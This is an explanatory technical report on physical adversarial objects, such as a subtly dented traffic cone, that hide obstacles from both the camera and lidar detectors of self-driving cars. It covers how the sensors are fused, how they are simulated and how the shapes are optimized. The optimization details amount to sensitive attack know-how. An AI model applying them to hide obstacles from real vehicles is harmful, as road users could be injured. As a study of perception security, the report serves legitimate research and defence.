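# Single physical objects that fool camera and lidar detectors at the same time

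## How cameras and lidar are combined to detect obstacles

An adversarial object is a physical object whose shape, and sometimes colour, is computed to make a detector fail. Some of these objects defeat two of a self-driving car's detectors at once, one that uses camera images and one that uses laser scans from a lidar. The clearest example is a traffic cone. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) took a digital model of an ordinary metre-high cone and moved the points of its surface by about three centimetres on average, which made it look slightly worn. They tested it in a simulator with a car running Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The car stopped for the ordinary cone but hit the altered one because neither detector had reported an obstacle. The method is called MSF-ADV, where MSF stands for multi-sensor fusion.

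Fusion means combining the readings of several sensors. Engineers adopted it mainly for accuracy, but security researchers also came to see it as a defence, reasoning that if an attack fools one sensor, the other will still detect the obstacle. Whether this defence works depends a good deal on what the sensors measure and how the software merges their readings.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records light on a grid of pixels, producing a colour image without distances. A lidar measures distance by firing a laser pulse in a known direction and timing the echo. The distance is *d = ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, *t* is the delay and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. An obstacle ten metres away returns the pulse after about 67 billionths of a second. Each echo gives a point in space and the strength of the reflection, and all the points together form a point cloud.

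Lidar point clouds are sparse. The experiments in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) used a Velodyne VLP-16, which has 16 lasers spaced two degrees apart vertically. At ten metres, neighbouring rows of points are about 35 centimetres apart, so only about three rows land on a metre-high cone. Bigger units produce denser point clouds, but a camera image of the same cone is still far denser.

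Cameras and lidar are combined because their strengths complement each other. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a review of fusion methods, reports that cameras provide the rich detail needed for signs and lane markings, while lidar provides precise geometry that does not depend on daylight. Cameras work poorly in glare and darkness, and fog impairs both sensors, so they sometimes fail together even without an attacker.

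A detector is the software, nowadays a neural network, that turns a sensor reading into a list of obstacles. Each entry has a box, a class and a confidence score. For the cone, these might be a rectangle in the image, the label "traffic cone" and a score of 0.92. The software then discards entries with low scores. An attacker can therefore hide an object from the detector by lowering its score enough, even if the camera and lidar still record it.

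Apollo's lidar software can miss an obstacle at several steps. It divides the ground into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarises the points in each cell with eight numbers, including the number of points and the height of the highest one. A network then estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. According to Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, the software keeps cells that score above 0.5, joins them into clusters, and draws boxes only around clusters that have an average confidence above 0.1 and contain more than three points.

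### Rules, cascades and learned fusion

Surveys usually classify fusion systems by stage as early, middle or late, but papers apply these labels inconsistently. Wei and colleagues classify Frustum-PointNet, a well-known detector, as early fusion, while *DecoratingFusion* (2025) lists it as a classic example of late fusion. For security, it is more useful to classify systems by whether one sensor can still report an obstacle after the other has missed it. Rule-based fusion, cascaded detectors and learned fusion differ in this respect.

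Under rule-based fusion, the camera and the lidar each have a complete detector. For the cone, the camera network outputs a rectangle in the image and the lidar network outputs a box in space. The software projects the box into the image and records one obstacle if the box and the rectangle overlap by more than a threshold. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on self-driving perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes this as the standard matching step. If only one detector has found the cone, a hand-written priority rule decides the result. Apollo and Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system, both worked this way in 2021. The MSF-ADV paper suggests, plausibly, that engineers use this design because they can swap either network, trace an error to its source and add safety rules by hand.

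A cascaded detector processes the camera image first and uses the result to select which lidar points to examine. *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) uses Frustum-PointNet as its example. In this detector, an image network draws a rectangle around a suspected obstacle, and simple geometry extends the rectangle into the scene as a widening wedge, the frustum. Further networks take only the lidar points inside the wedge, separate obstacle from background and fit a box. The version attacked in the paper looked for cars, but a cone would be processed the same way. If the image network draws no rectangle around the cone, the later networks never examine its lidar points, however clear they are. Once there is a rectangle, the system always produces a box, because it was designed on the assumption that each wedge contains one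 object. An attacker who wants the object to go undetected would therefore do better to start with the image.

In learned fusion, one network converts the image and the point cloud into features, which are intermediate arrays of numbers, and merges them before it proposes any boxes, so the camera and lidar don't produce separate detections. EPNet, the other detector that Abdelfattah and colleagues attacked, attaches image features to the lidar points at several depths of the network. MMF, the detector attacked in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021), projects image features into 3D space and outputs boxes on a bird's-eye view, a map of the scene from above. With learned fusion, the cone's pixels and its lidar points contribute to a single confidence score, and how much each counts is determined by training rather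 than a written rule.

Wei and colleagues express the difference compactly. Fusion of finished decisions computes

*Z* = *G*(*z*₁, *z*₂),

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the outputs of the two detectors and *G* merges them. Fusion of features computes

*Z* = *H*(*G*(*F*₁, *F*₂)),

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the features from each sensor and *H* turns the merged features into boxes. They also report that feature-level fusion is now the most widely used kind. That matters for reading the cone result, since Apollo merged its detectors by rules and the MSF-ADV team left learned fusion to later work.

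### The claim that fusion protects

*Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, states that fusion ordinarily assumes at least one sensor provides reliable information under most conditions. This is reasonable for darkness or glare. The security claim for fusion extends the assumption to deliberate attacks. As Cao and colleagues formulate it in the MSF-ADV paper, there is always some possible fusion algorithm that can rely on an unattacked sensor to detect or prevent the attack, as long as the attacker has not attacked every sensor at once.

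This means only that a suitable rule exists, not that any actual car uses it. The rule also has to rely on the right sensor when the two disagree. Suppose the lidar detector reports an obstacle and the camera detector doesn't. If the car brakes when either detector reports an obstacle, it will brake for a cone that an attacker has hidden from the camera, but also for an obstacle that an attacker has faked in the lidar data. If it brakes only when both agree, it will ignore the fake obstacle but also fail to brake for the cone.

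The claim is also hard to refute because it is weak. Beating Apollo's particular rule would prove little, because a defender could always propose another one. An object missing from both lists of detections would refute the claim, since a rule that merges the lists would have no detection of that object to use. Cao and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if the camera model and the lidar model both missed the object.

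None of the earlier attacks met that standard. On the camera side, researchers had fooled networks with stickers, posters and paint on traffic signs. These change an object's colour, and colour barely affects the travel time of a laser pulse. (The lidar does record the strength of the echo as well, but in 2019 Cao, Xiao and colleagues thought it unclear how a pattern designed for daylight would carry over to an invisible laser.)

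Lidar could be attacked by spoofing, in which the attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor to create false echoes. Cao, Zhou and colleagues used it to make Apollo's lidar software report a fake obstacle about five metres ahead, succeeding about 75% of the time. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reached a success rate of about 80% on several lidar detectors without needing knowledge of their internals. Both results concern only lidar perception. Lasers can also disturb cameras, but according to the MSF-ADV paper, no one had studied whether they could fool a camera-based detection model. An attacker might use a sticker and a laser together, but this would require more equipment and precise timing between the two.

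A few researchers had tampered with both inputs digitally. Tu, Li and colleagues object that one such study, from 2020, perturbed the image and the point cloud independently, so the two no longer matched and perhaps no physical object could produce both. That objection seems right, and it is why these experiments are weak evidence of what would happen on roads.

Changing the object's shape avoids this problem. If a patch of the cone's surface is pushed inwards and tilted slightly, the laser beams that used to hit it return from somewhere else or miss the cone altogether. In the image, the outline shifts or the patch catches the sun at another angle, so pixel values change as well. One physical change therefore affects both detectors, and their readings agree because they come from the same object. Cao and colleagues altered only the shape, since odd colours would make a cone conspicuous and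 are hard to print faithfully. The other two joint studies of 2021 also varied colour, which gives extra influence over the camera but very little over the lidar. In either case, the hard part is finding a shape that lowers both scores together.

### How researchers describe an attack and count its successes

All of this work represents the object as a mesh, a surface made of triangles and defined by the positions of their corners, or vertices. Tu, Li and colleagues began with a ball of 162 vertices and 320 triangles. Each vertex has three coordinates, so searching for a shape means searching over 486 numbers. Moving one vertex changes the triangles that meet there. The texture, meaning the colours on the triangles, adds more numbers. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) preferred meshes to the alternatives because they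 are compact and a program can calculate exactly where a laser beam meets a triangle.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector completely and can compute how a small movement of each vertex changes the confidence score. Someone who downloads Apollo's published models is in this position. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the object on one detector and tries it on another, where it may work much less well. Tu, Ren and colleagues computed a mesh for car roofs against PIXOR, a lidar detector. The mesh hid the car from PIXOR 77.3% of the time, but from PointPillars, which groups the points differently, only 8.2% of the time. White-box figures are therefore best read as measures of what a well-informed attacker can do, and they may be a poor guide to attacks on a car whose software is secret.

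Researchers judge whether a detector has found an object by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. If a car is four metres long and two wide, seen from above, and the predicted box is the right size but one metre too far forward, the boxes share six square metres and cover ten, so the IoU is 0.6. Abdelfattah and colleagues and Tu, Li and colleagues both count a car as detected only if the IoU is above 0.7. They would therefore count this box as a miss, although a self-driving car might well brake for it. Some of the "hidden" cars in these studies may have been detected but with a misplaced box like this one.

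Average precision measures a detector's overall performance. If a detector outputs eight boxes for scenes containing ten cars, and six of the boxes are correct, its precision is 75% and its recall (the share of real cars found) is 60%. Accepting boxes with lower scores usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the mean precision over the whole range of recall, so it falls when the detector misses cars or draws boxes where there is no car.

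The attack success rate is narrower, and its definition varies. For hidden cars, Abdelfattah and colleagues and Tu, Li and colleagues count only cars that the detector found before the object was added. If the detector found 90 of 100 cars and then misses 45 of those 90, the rate is 50%. Tu, Li and colleagues also publish an overall rate that includes attempts to make the detector report an obstacle that isn't there. The MSF-ADV rate counts an attack as successful only if two separate detectors miss the object. Percentages from these papers can't be reliably compared without checking how each paper defines the rate.

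A high success rate means little without a control object, because any strange lump on a car's roof might confuse a detector. If a computed shape hides 40 cars in 100 and a plain grey ball of about the same size hides 10, the computation accounts for only the other 30. Abdelfattah and colleagues used a grey ball as their control, Tu, Li and colleagues used randomly generated meshes, and the MSF-ADV team used cones with random dents.

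### Origins

The method was first used against lidar alone. In 2019 Cao, Xiao and colleagues published what they believed to be the first adversarial mesh against a lidar detection system. They computed it against Apollo, optimizing it for single scans, and tested a 3D-printed copy with a lidar on a moving car. A year later Tu, Ren and colleagues computed a single object that works on many cars in many scenes. They reported that, placed on a car's roof, it hid the car from a lidar detector about 80% of the time. Three studies extended the idea to camera and lidar together in 2021. Cao, Wang and colleagues put obstacles on the road to attack rule-based fusion, building on their 2020 paper about attacks that used shape alone. Tu, Li and colleagues attacked learned fusion with an object on a car's roof, and Abdelfattah and colleagues used the same placement against both a cascaded detector and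 one with learned fusion. Khan and colleagues later reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception, published between 2019 and 2025, and found that only a few dealt with fusion.

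## Rendering one object into a camera image and a lidar point cloud

To find an adversarial shape, a program starts from an ordinary cone (or a ball, for the roof objects), runs the detectors, moves each vertex slightly in the direction that lowers their scores, and repeats. Cao, Wang and colleagues say this usually takes thousands of rounds, and their own cone attack ran for about 1,000. If printing each version and driving past it took one day, 1,000 rounds would take nearly three years. Researchers therefore simulate both sensors and print an object only once its shape is final.

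The simulation also has to provide the gradient, which gives the direction of each correction. The gradient is how much the confidence score would change if one coordinate of one vertex changed slightly. A program could estimate it by moving one coordinate at a time and rendering the object again, but the ball in the roof studies has 486 coordinates, so every round would need 487 renderings. Differentiable rendering instead simulates the sensor with formulas that have usable derivatives, so the program can work backwards from the score to all the coordinates at once.

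Only the object is artificial. The road, the other cars and the trees come from real recordings, mostly from KITTI, a public dataset of camera images and lidar sweeps (full scans of the surroundings). In the MSF-ADV experiments, each scenario is a single KITTI frame, with one image, one point cloud and the calibration data that relate the two sensors.

### Placing the mesh

MSF-ADV defines the object in lidar coordinates because the lidar already works in three dimensions. In the examples below, the lidar is at the origin, *x* points forwards, *y* points left and *z* points up, and distances are in metres.

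A 4 × 4 matrix turns the mesh to the right heading and moves it into position. Abdelfattah and colleagues write this as

*v* = *T*(*v*⁰ + Δ*v*),

where *v*⁰ is a vertex of the original mesh, Δ*v* is the displacement that the optimization searches for, and *T* combines the turn with the move. Take a vertex 20 centimetres in front of a cone's axis and 50 centimetres above its base, at (0.2, 0, 0.5). A quarter turn to the left brings it to (0, 0.2, 0.5). If the cone stands seven metres ahead of a lidar mounted 1.7 metres above the road, the vertex ends up at (7, 0.2, −1.2). Seven metres is the distance in most of the MSF-ADV experiments, because it is roughly the braking distance at 25 miles per hour.

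Placing an object on a car's roof is harder because KITTI labels each car with a box, which doesn't follow the curve of the bodywork. A lidar mounted at about roof height also usually records few points on the roof. Tu, Ren and colleagues dealt with this in 2020 by fitting a complete car shape to the recorded points, and Tu, Li and colleagues used the same method for their attack on camera and lidar together.

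The method begins with a library of vehicle models. Each is a signed distance function, a formula that gives the distance from any point in space to the car's surface, with opposite signs inside and outside and zero on the surface. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, reduces the differences between the models to a short list of numbers, *z*. Changing one of them might lengthen the bonnet or raise the roof. The program then looks for the list that brings the surface closest to the recorded points:

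*z*\* = arg min Σ *F*(*p*; *θ*(*z*))².

The sum runs over the lidar points *p* inside the car's box, *F* is the signed distance, and *θ*(*z*) gives the shape for *z*. A lower sum means a better fit. For example, if three points lie one, two and three centimetres from a candidate surface, the sum is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The standard marching cubes algorithm then turns the best-fitting surface into a mesh, and the top 20 centimetres of the mesh count as the roof. The object goes at the centre of the roof and faces the same way as the car.

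Because the fit needs enough points, Tu, Ren and colleagues dropped every car with fewer than ten. Their results therefore leave out many of the most distant and most hidden cars. They also let the optimization move the object up to ten centimetres across the roof, but not vertically, because vertical movement could leave it floating above the car or sunk into it. Abdelfattah and colleagues skipped the fitting and positioned their object from the labelled box, which is simpler but makes the object's position only as accurate as the box.

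The next step is to find where the same vertices lie in the camera image. The camera sits in a different place from the lidar, and a calibration matrix, which engineers obtain by measuring the relative positions of the two sensors, converts lidar coordinates into camera coordinates (*X*, *Y*, *Z*). Here *X* points right, *Y* points down and *Z* is the distance in front of the camera. The pixel follows from

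column = *f X*/*Z* + *c*ₓ and row = *f Y*/*Z* + *c*ᵧ,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels and (*c*ₓ, *c*ᵧ) is the centre of the image. Suppose the camera is 30 centimetres in front of the lidar and ten centimetres below it, with a focal length of 700 pixels and its image centre at column 600, row 180. The cone vertex from before is then at (−0.2, 1.1, 6.7) in camera coordinates, and it appears in column 579, row 295.

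### Tracing the laser beams

To simulate a scan, a program first needs the directions of the laser beams. Tu, Li and colleagues generate them from the sensor's specified number of beams and rotation rate. Abdelfattah and colleagues do much the same and add a little noise to match the real device.

In 2019, Cao, Xiao and colleagues instead drew a line from the lidar to every point in a recorded scan and reused those directions for the simulated beams. They argued that this preserves the fluctuations of a real sensor. However, beams that went into open sky left no points in the scan, so the simulator omits them. This hardly matters for a box on the road, but a tall object might lose some of its points.

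For each beam, the simulator has to find the triangles that the beam hits. All the roof studies use an algorithm that Möller and Trumbore (1997) published in *Fast, Minimum Storage Ray-Triangle Intersection*. It relies on the fact that any point in a triangle is a weighted average of the three corners. For a beam that starts at *O* and runs in direction *D*, and a triangle with corners *A*, *B* and *C*, the algorithm solves

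*O* + *tD* = *aA* + *bB* + *cC*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

If *D* has length 1, *t* is the distance to the hit. A negative weight means that the beam passes outside the triangle.

Take a beam that runs straight ahead, so that *O* = (0, 0, 0) and *D* = (1, 0, 0). The corners are *A* = (10, −0.1, −0.1), *B* = (10, 0.1, −0.1) and *C* = (10, 0, 0.1). There is one equation for each dimension:

- Height: 0 = −0.1*a* − 0.1*b* + 0.1*c*. So *c* = *a* + *b*, and since the weights add up to 1, *c* = 0.5.
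- Sideways: 0 = −0.1*a* + 0.1*b*. So *a* = *b* = 0.25.
- Forwards: *t* = 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.

All the weights are positive, so the beam hits the triangle and the simulated lidar records a point at (10, 0, 0).

If corner *C* moves four centimetres back and four centimetres to the left, to (10.04, 0.04, 0.1), the height equation doesn't change, so *c* is still 0.5, while *a* and *b* become 0.35 and 0.15. The distance becomes 0.35 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.5 × 10.04 = 10.02, so the recorded point moves two centimetres away from the lidar. This is half of *C*'s backward movement because *C* has a weight of one half. When a triangle squarely faces the beam, as this one did at the start, a corner's weight is exactly the derivative that the optimization needs.

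In the image, corner *C* also moves nearly three pixels left, from column 600 to column 597, along with the two edges that meet there. The lidar point, if projected into the image, shifts by less than a fiftieth of a pixel, because it can only move along its beam and the camera is close to that beam. In this example, the lidar reading changes because *C* moved back, and the image changes almost entirely because *C* moved left. If the triangle were tilted, moving *C* sideways would also change the measured distance.

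A simulated lidar beam that enters a closed mesh hits a second triangle on its way out. The simulator keeps only the nearest hit because a real pulse would reflect off the front of a solid object.

### Drawing the object in the image

To draw the mesh, a renderer projects its vertices, works out which triangles cover each pixel (rasterization), and colours the pixel to match the nearest one. In traditional rendering, no other triangle affects the pixel, according to *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020), which describes a software library for this kind of work. The projection has useful derivatives, but rasterization does not, because a triangle either covers the centre of a pixel or doesn't.

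Suppose a pixel shows grey road with a brightness of 0.2, and the edge of a cone with a brightness of 0.8 lies four pixels to its left. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the pixel stays at 0.2. If it moves four, the pixel jumps to 0.8. The slope of the pixel's brightness with respect to the edge's position is zero except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so an optimizer that relies on the slope won't move the edge. This is why *GenDR* (2022), a paper on a general differentiable renderer, warns that ordinary renderers are technically differentiable almost everywhere but may not give meaningful gradients.

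One remedy, used in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017), is to draw the image with sharp edges as usual but treat the sudden change in brightness as gradual when computing gradients. In the example, brightness would rise by 0.6 over four pixels, a slope of 0.15 per pixel. The renderer also sets the slope to zero when moving the edge can't help, for example when the pixel needs to become darker but moving the edge towards it could only make it brighter. MSF-ADV uses this renderer for its camera images.

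Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, changed the picture itself. In their renderer every triangle has some probability of covering every pixel:

*P* = sigmoid(±*d*²/*σ*).

Here *d* is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge, the sign is plus inside the triangle and minus outside, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *σ* controls the blur. With the default value of 0.0001, a pixel exactly on the edge has a probability of 0.5. At a distance of 0.01 (in the renderer's own image units), the probability is 0.73 inside and 0.27 outside, and at 0.03 outside it is about 0.0001. The probability never reaches zero, so there is always some slope to follow, even if it is very small.

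The soft rasterizer then blends the colours of all the triangles. Each triangle's weight is proportional to *P* × exp(*z*/*γ*), where *z* is now a measure of nearness and *γ* is another constant. Nearer triangles get most of the weight, but hidden ones keep a little, which lets gradients reach them. At the default *γ* = 0.0001, a difference of 0.001 in *z* gives the nearer triangle about 22,000 times as much weight, so the result still looks much like an ordinary image.

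Liu and colleagues criticise the older method because its gradient doesn't match the picture it draws, which can make the optimization unpredictable. They add that it provides no gradient for hidden triangles or for a triangle's depth. Tu, Li and colleagues chose the soft rasterizer so that gradients could reach hidden and distant vertices. For the MSF-ADV cone, the missing depth gradient is probably less serious than it sounds, because the lidar half of the simulation measures depth directly. The soft rasterizer also lets colour leak past the object's outline, which is why Kato and colleagues kept a sharp picture for drawing.

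Lidar simulation also has a problem at the object's edges. While a beam hits the object, the measured distance changes smoothly as the vertices move. But if a dent shifts the outline so that the beam misses the object, the measured point jumps to whatever is behind it, perhaps 15 metres farther away, and the derivative of the distance does not capture that jump. Tu, Li and colleagues soften the image but use ordinary intersections for the beams, so their optimization can presumably bend the surface under a beam more easily than it can move the surface out of the beam's path.

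The camera image also depends on the object's colour and lighting. Tu, Li and colleagues give each of the 320 triangles a five-by-five grid of colours, which comes to 24,000 numbers to optimize. Abdelfattah and colleagues assign one colour to each vertex and blend the colours across the triangles. This takes only 486 numbers and rules out the abrupt colour changes typical of attacks that alter single pixels.

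The MSF-ADV cone keeps its ordinary colours, so apart from the outline, only the shading can change. Kato and colleagues multiply a surface's colour by

*l*ₐ + (*n* · *s*) *l*ₛ,

where *l*ₐ is the general light, *l*ₛ is the strength of the sun, *n* is the direction in which the surface faces and *s* is the direction of the sun. If both lights are 0.5, a patch that squarely faces the sun has a factor of 1. Tilting it by 30 degrees lowers the factor to 0.93, and the patch becomes 7% darker. A shallow dent can therefore produce only a modest change in brightness, although many dents together can produce a pattern.

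The two roof studies use similar lighting. Tu, Li and colleagues model the sun as an infinitely distant light with parallel rays, while Abdelfattah and colleagues light the object from above at 45 degrees. If the real sun was elsewhere or behind clouds when the photograph was taken, the inserted object is lit differently from everything around it.

### Fitting the object into a recorded scene

An object pasted straight onto a recording would appear in front of everything, including things closer to the sensor. To prevent this in the point cloud, Tu, Li and colleagues keep only the nearer point when a recorded point and a simulated one lie along the same beam. For example, a simulated point on the object at ten metres replaces a recorded point on a parked van at 20 metres, but is discarded if the beam had hit a pole at eight metres.

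Cao, Xiao and colleagues also removed the background points that their object would block. Tu, Ren and colleagues added their object's points but kept all the original ones, so their detectors received some points from surfaces that a solid object would have hidden.

The image is harder because a photograph contains no distances. Tu, Li and colleagues first project the recorded lidar points onto the image, which gives distances for scattered pixels. A depth-completion model, which is a neural network, then uses these distances and the colour image to estimate the distance at every other pixel. The program draws a pixel of the object only where the object is nearer than the estimate. If the pole is eight metres away and the object is ten, the pole hides the part of the object behind it.

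If the network misjudges the edge of the pole, a strip of the object will be visible where the pole should hide it, or hidden where it should be visible. Tu, Li and colleagues use the network only to make the simulation more realistic and don't try to fool it. The MSF-ADV scenarios depend less on this step because the cone stands a few metres ahead in the car's own lane, where other objects rarely block it from view.

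Timing is another complication. Tu, Li and colleagues point out that a lidar collects its points while it rotates, whereas a camera records its whole image at one moment. This makes the calibration slightly inaccurate for points measured before or after the photograph. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 75 centimetres in a twentieth of a second. A simulator that puts the object in a single position for both sensors aligns the image and point cloud more closely than sensors on a moving car would.

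### What the simulators leave out

Tu, Li and colleagues say they leave out transparency, reflective materials and shadows because each would require sophisticated physics-based rendering, which would be too slow at their scale. Casting beams at triangles also gives only the position of each point, not how strong the echo will be or whether the lidar will register it.

| Left out | Effect on the camera image | Effect on the lidar point cloud |
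|---|---|---|
| Reflective materials | Reflections and glare are missing | A real pulse could bounce away and leave no point, or a false one further off |
| Transparent materials | The background doesn't show through | A real pulse could pass through and return from something behind |
| Shadows | The object casts no shadow, and its bumps don't shade one another | None, since a lidar supplies its own light |
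| Realistic return intensity | None | The strength recorded for each point may be wrong |
| Lost returns | None | The object has too many points, especially on dark or steeply angled surfaces |

How much these omissions matter depends on the object and the detector. Leaving out mirror and glass effects matters little for a matt plastic cone, but a real cone casts a shadow on a sunny day and the simulated one doesn't. Tu, Ren and colleagues chose to attack versions of detectors that don't use return intensity, so leaving it out makes no difference to those detectors. Apollo and Autoware.AI do use it, according to the MSF-ADV paper, so the finish of a printed cone could change what their lidar networks receive.

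Lost returns may even help an attacker hide an obstacle. Apollo ignores clusters of three points or fewer, so a real cone that returns fewer points than the simulated one should be, if anything, harder to detect. But if the attacker is hiding a car by putting an object on its roof, lost returns might let the detector find the car again. The car still returns its own points, and the attack may depend on a particular arrangement of extra points above them. Researchers have to print the object and scan it to find out, and this report covers the results of such tests later.

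Later attack research has changed how researchers test objects more than how they render them. One exception is AdvMTO, an attack meant to keep working over successive frames, which renders with surfels (small discs that stand in for a surface). But *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still inserts the object by intersecting beams with triangles, and its framework covers only lidar.

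They add a separate test, computing each object on KITTI recordings and then trying it on data from CARLA, a driving simulator that generates the entire scene. The MSF-ADV team had similarly run the cone's crash test in LGSVL, a simulator built on the Unity game engine, rather than in the renderer that had produced the shape. An object that worked only because of a quirk in one renderer would probably fail in the other. However, a second simulator can't expose an error that both share. If neither models lost lidar returns, for instance, neither test will show whether the object still works when returns are lost.

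## Optimizing the object's shape and colour against the detectors

Once both sensors are simulated, finding the cone's shape is a minimization problem. For MSF-ADV, Cao and colleagues set it out as follows:

minimize E[*L*ₐ(*t*(*S*′)) + *λL*ᵣ(*S*′, *S*)] over *S*′, subject to ‖*S*′ − *S*‖ ≤ *ε*.

*S* is the mesh of the ordinary cone, and *S*′ is the altered mesh, in which the vertices have moved but are connected by the same triangles. *L*ₐ is the detection loss, which is high when the detectors are confident that an object is there. *t* is a random placement of the cone in front of the car, and E is the average over such placements. *L*ᵣ is the realizability penalty, which grows if the surface becomes jagged or sinks into the road. *λ* is the weight on this penalty, set to 20.

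The condition at the end limits how far a vertex can move. In most of the experiments *ε* is two centimetres along each of the three axes, so a vertex can move up to about 3.5 centimetres diagonally. The optimization uses nearly all of this allowance. Summed over the three axes, the cone's vertices move 5.92 centimetres on average, out of a possible six. A tighter limit makes the attack less reliable. In simulation it succeeded in all 100 scenes with a limit of two centimetres, in 93 with one centimetre and in 76 with half a centimetre.

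The example run in *MSF-ADV*, the code Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) released with their paper, uses a limit of 0.2, but the paper's table of settings lists 0.02. The instructions don't state the unit. If both values are in metres, the example allows ten times as much movement as the experiments did, and its cone would look much more than slightly worn.

### One round of the optimization

The program starts from the ordinary cone with a small displacement added. It draws a distance between 5 and 35 metres, a sideways offset of up to 30 centimetres and a rotation of up to five degrees, and places the cone accordingly. The renderers insert it into the recorded point cloud and image. Preprocessing converts the point cloud into the grid of features that the lidar network takes as input, both networks run, and the program reads off their confidence at the cone's position. As a formula,

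*L*ₐ = *O*(*M*(*P*(*R*₁, *R*₂))),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rendered point cloud and image, *P* is the preprocessing, *M* stands for the networks and *O* picks out the confidence scores.

The program then calculates the derivative of each detector's score with respect to each vertex coordinate, working back through the grid features and laser points for the lidar and through the pixels for the camera. It adds the two derivatives for each coordinate. If moving a vertex one millimetre to the left lowers the camera score by 0.004 but raises the lidar score by 0.001, the combined score falls by 0.003, so the program moves the vertex left unless the realizability penalty outweighs that reduction.

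After the step, the program enforces the limit. If a vertex was 1.9 centimetres from its original position along one axis and the step takes it to 2.2, the program puts it back at 2.0. This is projected gradient descent, a form of gradient descent that corrects any step leaving the permitted range. The corrected mesh goes into the next round.

The procedure is somewhat sensitive to its settings. In a test on 20 scenes, a step size ten times larger reduced the success rate from 100% to 75%, and a starting displacement ten times larger reduced it to 45%.

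### Grid cells and the missing gradient

The backward calculation fails at the lidar preprocessing unless the attacker replaces part of that preprocessing. Apollo groups points by grid cell and counts the points in each cell. If a cell contains five points and one of them moves a millimetre, the count almost always stays at five, but if the point crosses the cell's boundary, the count drops to four. The derivative of the count is therefore zero or undefined, as it was for the pixel at a sharp edge. The mean height of the points does change when a point moves up or down within its cell, but it also jumps when a point crosses into another cell.

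MSF-ADV replaces the yes-or-no answer with a weight between 0 and 1, which the paper calls soft point inclusion. The program finds the eight cells whose centres surround the point and divides the point among them. For a point at (*u*, *v*, *w*) and a cell of length *L*, width *W* and height *H* centred at (*u*ₘ, *v*ₘ, *w*ₘ), the weight is

(1 − |*u* − *u*ₘ|/*L*) × (1 − |*v* − *v*ₘ|/*W*) × (1 − |*w* − *w*ₘ|/*H*).

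This is trilinear interpolation. The paper's example has cells one unit long in each direction and a point at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1). The point lies in the cell centred at (1, 1, 0), so its distances from the centre are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and its weight there is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. The cell centred at (1, 0, 0) gets 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.216, and the other six neighbouring cells share the remaining 0.28.

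These weights change smoothly as the point moves, but they are inaccurate because the real preprocessing assigns each point to a single cell. A shape that hides the cone under the blurred features may therefore fail with the real ones. In the 2019 lidar attack by Cao, Xiao and colleagues, objects computed with the trilinear approximation didn't transfer reliably to Apollo's own preprocessing.

The remedy in both papers is a steeper function. MSF-ADV replaces the distance |*u* − *u*ₘ| with

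*d* = *L*/2 + (*L*/2) tanh(*μ*(|*u* − *u*ₘ| − *L*/2)),

and does the same for the other two directions. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, and *μ* sets how abruptly. With the paper's value of *μ* = 100, the first distance in the example gives tanh(100 × (0.2 − 0.5)) = tanh(−30), which is −1 to many decimal places. So *d* is practically zero and the factor for that direction is 1. The other two factors also come out as 1, and the point's weight in its own cell is 1, as it should be.

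But the gradient is now almost zero again. In the table below, the point moves from 0.7 to 0.69 in the second direction, towards the neighbouring cell. The first two columns of numbers are calculated from the formulas, and the success rates come from the paper's 20-scene test.

| Version | Weight in its own cell | Change after the move | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 0 | – |
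| Trilinear | 0.504 | −0.0072 | – |
| Tanh, *μ* = 10 | 0.979 | −0.0039 | 75% |
| Tanh, *μ* = 100 | 1.000 | Practically 0 | 100% |
| Tanh, *μ* = 1000 | 1.000 | Practically 0 | 60% |

With *μ* = 100, only points close to a boundary have a useful gradient. A point 0.01 inside the boundary has a weight of 0.88 in that direction, which falls to 0.5 at the boundary. With *μ* = 1000 that strip is ten times narrower, so fewer points contribute to the optimization. The success rates are consistent with the features being too inaccurate at *μ* = 10 and the gradient being too limited at *μ* = 1000. Random placement probably also helps, because each new position of the cone puts different points near a boundary.

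Cao, Xiao and colleagues had dealt with the same trade-off more explicitly. Their final version is a weighted mixture of the steep function and a linear one, which keeps some slope everywhere but loses some accuracy.

### From weights to features

Once each point has a weight, simple arithmetic gives the cell's features. For example, if two points lie well inside a cell, at heights of 0.2 and 0.4 metres, and a third lies exactly on its side boundary, at 0.6 metres, their weights are 1, 1 and 0.5.

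- The count is the sum of the weights, 2.5. Dividing it by the cell's size gives the density.
- The occupancy is 1 if the count is above zero and 0 otherwise. This is another jump, so in the backward calculation the program treats the occupancy as if it were equal to the count.
- The mean height is the weighted sum of the heights divided by the count: (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3)/2.5 = 0.36. The true mean would be 0.4 with the third point inside and 0.3 with it outside. (The program adds a tiny number to the count so that an empty cell doesn't cause a division by zero.)

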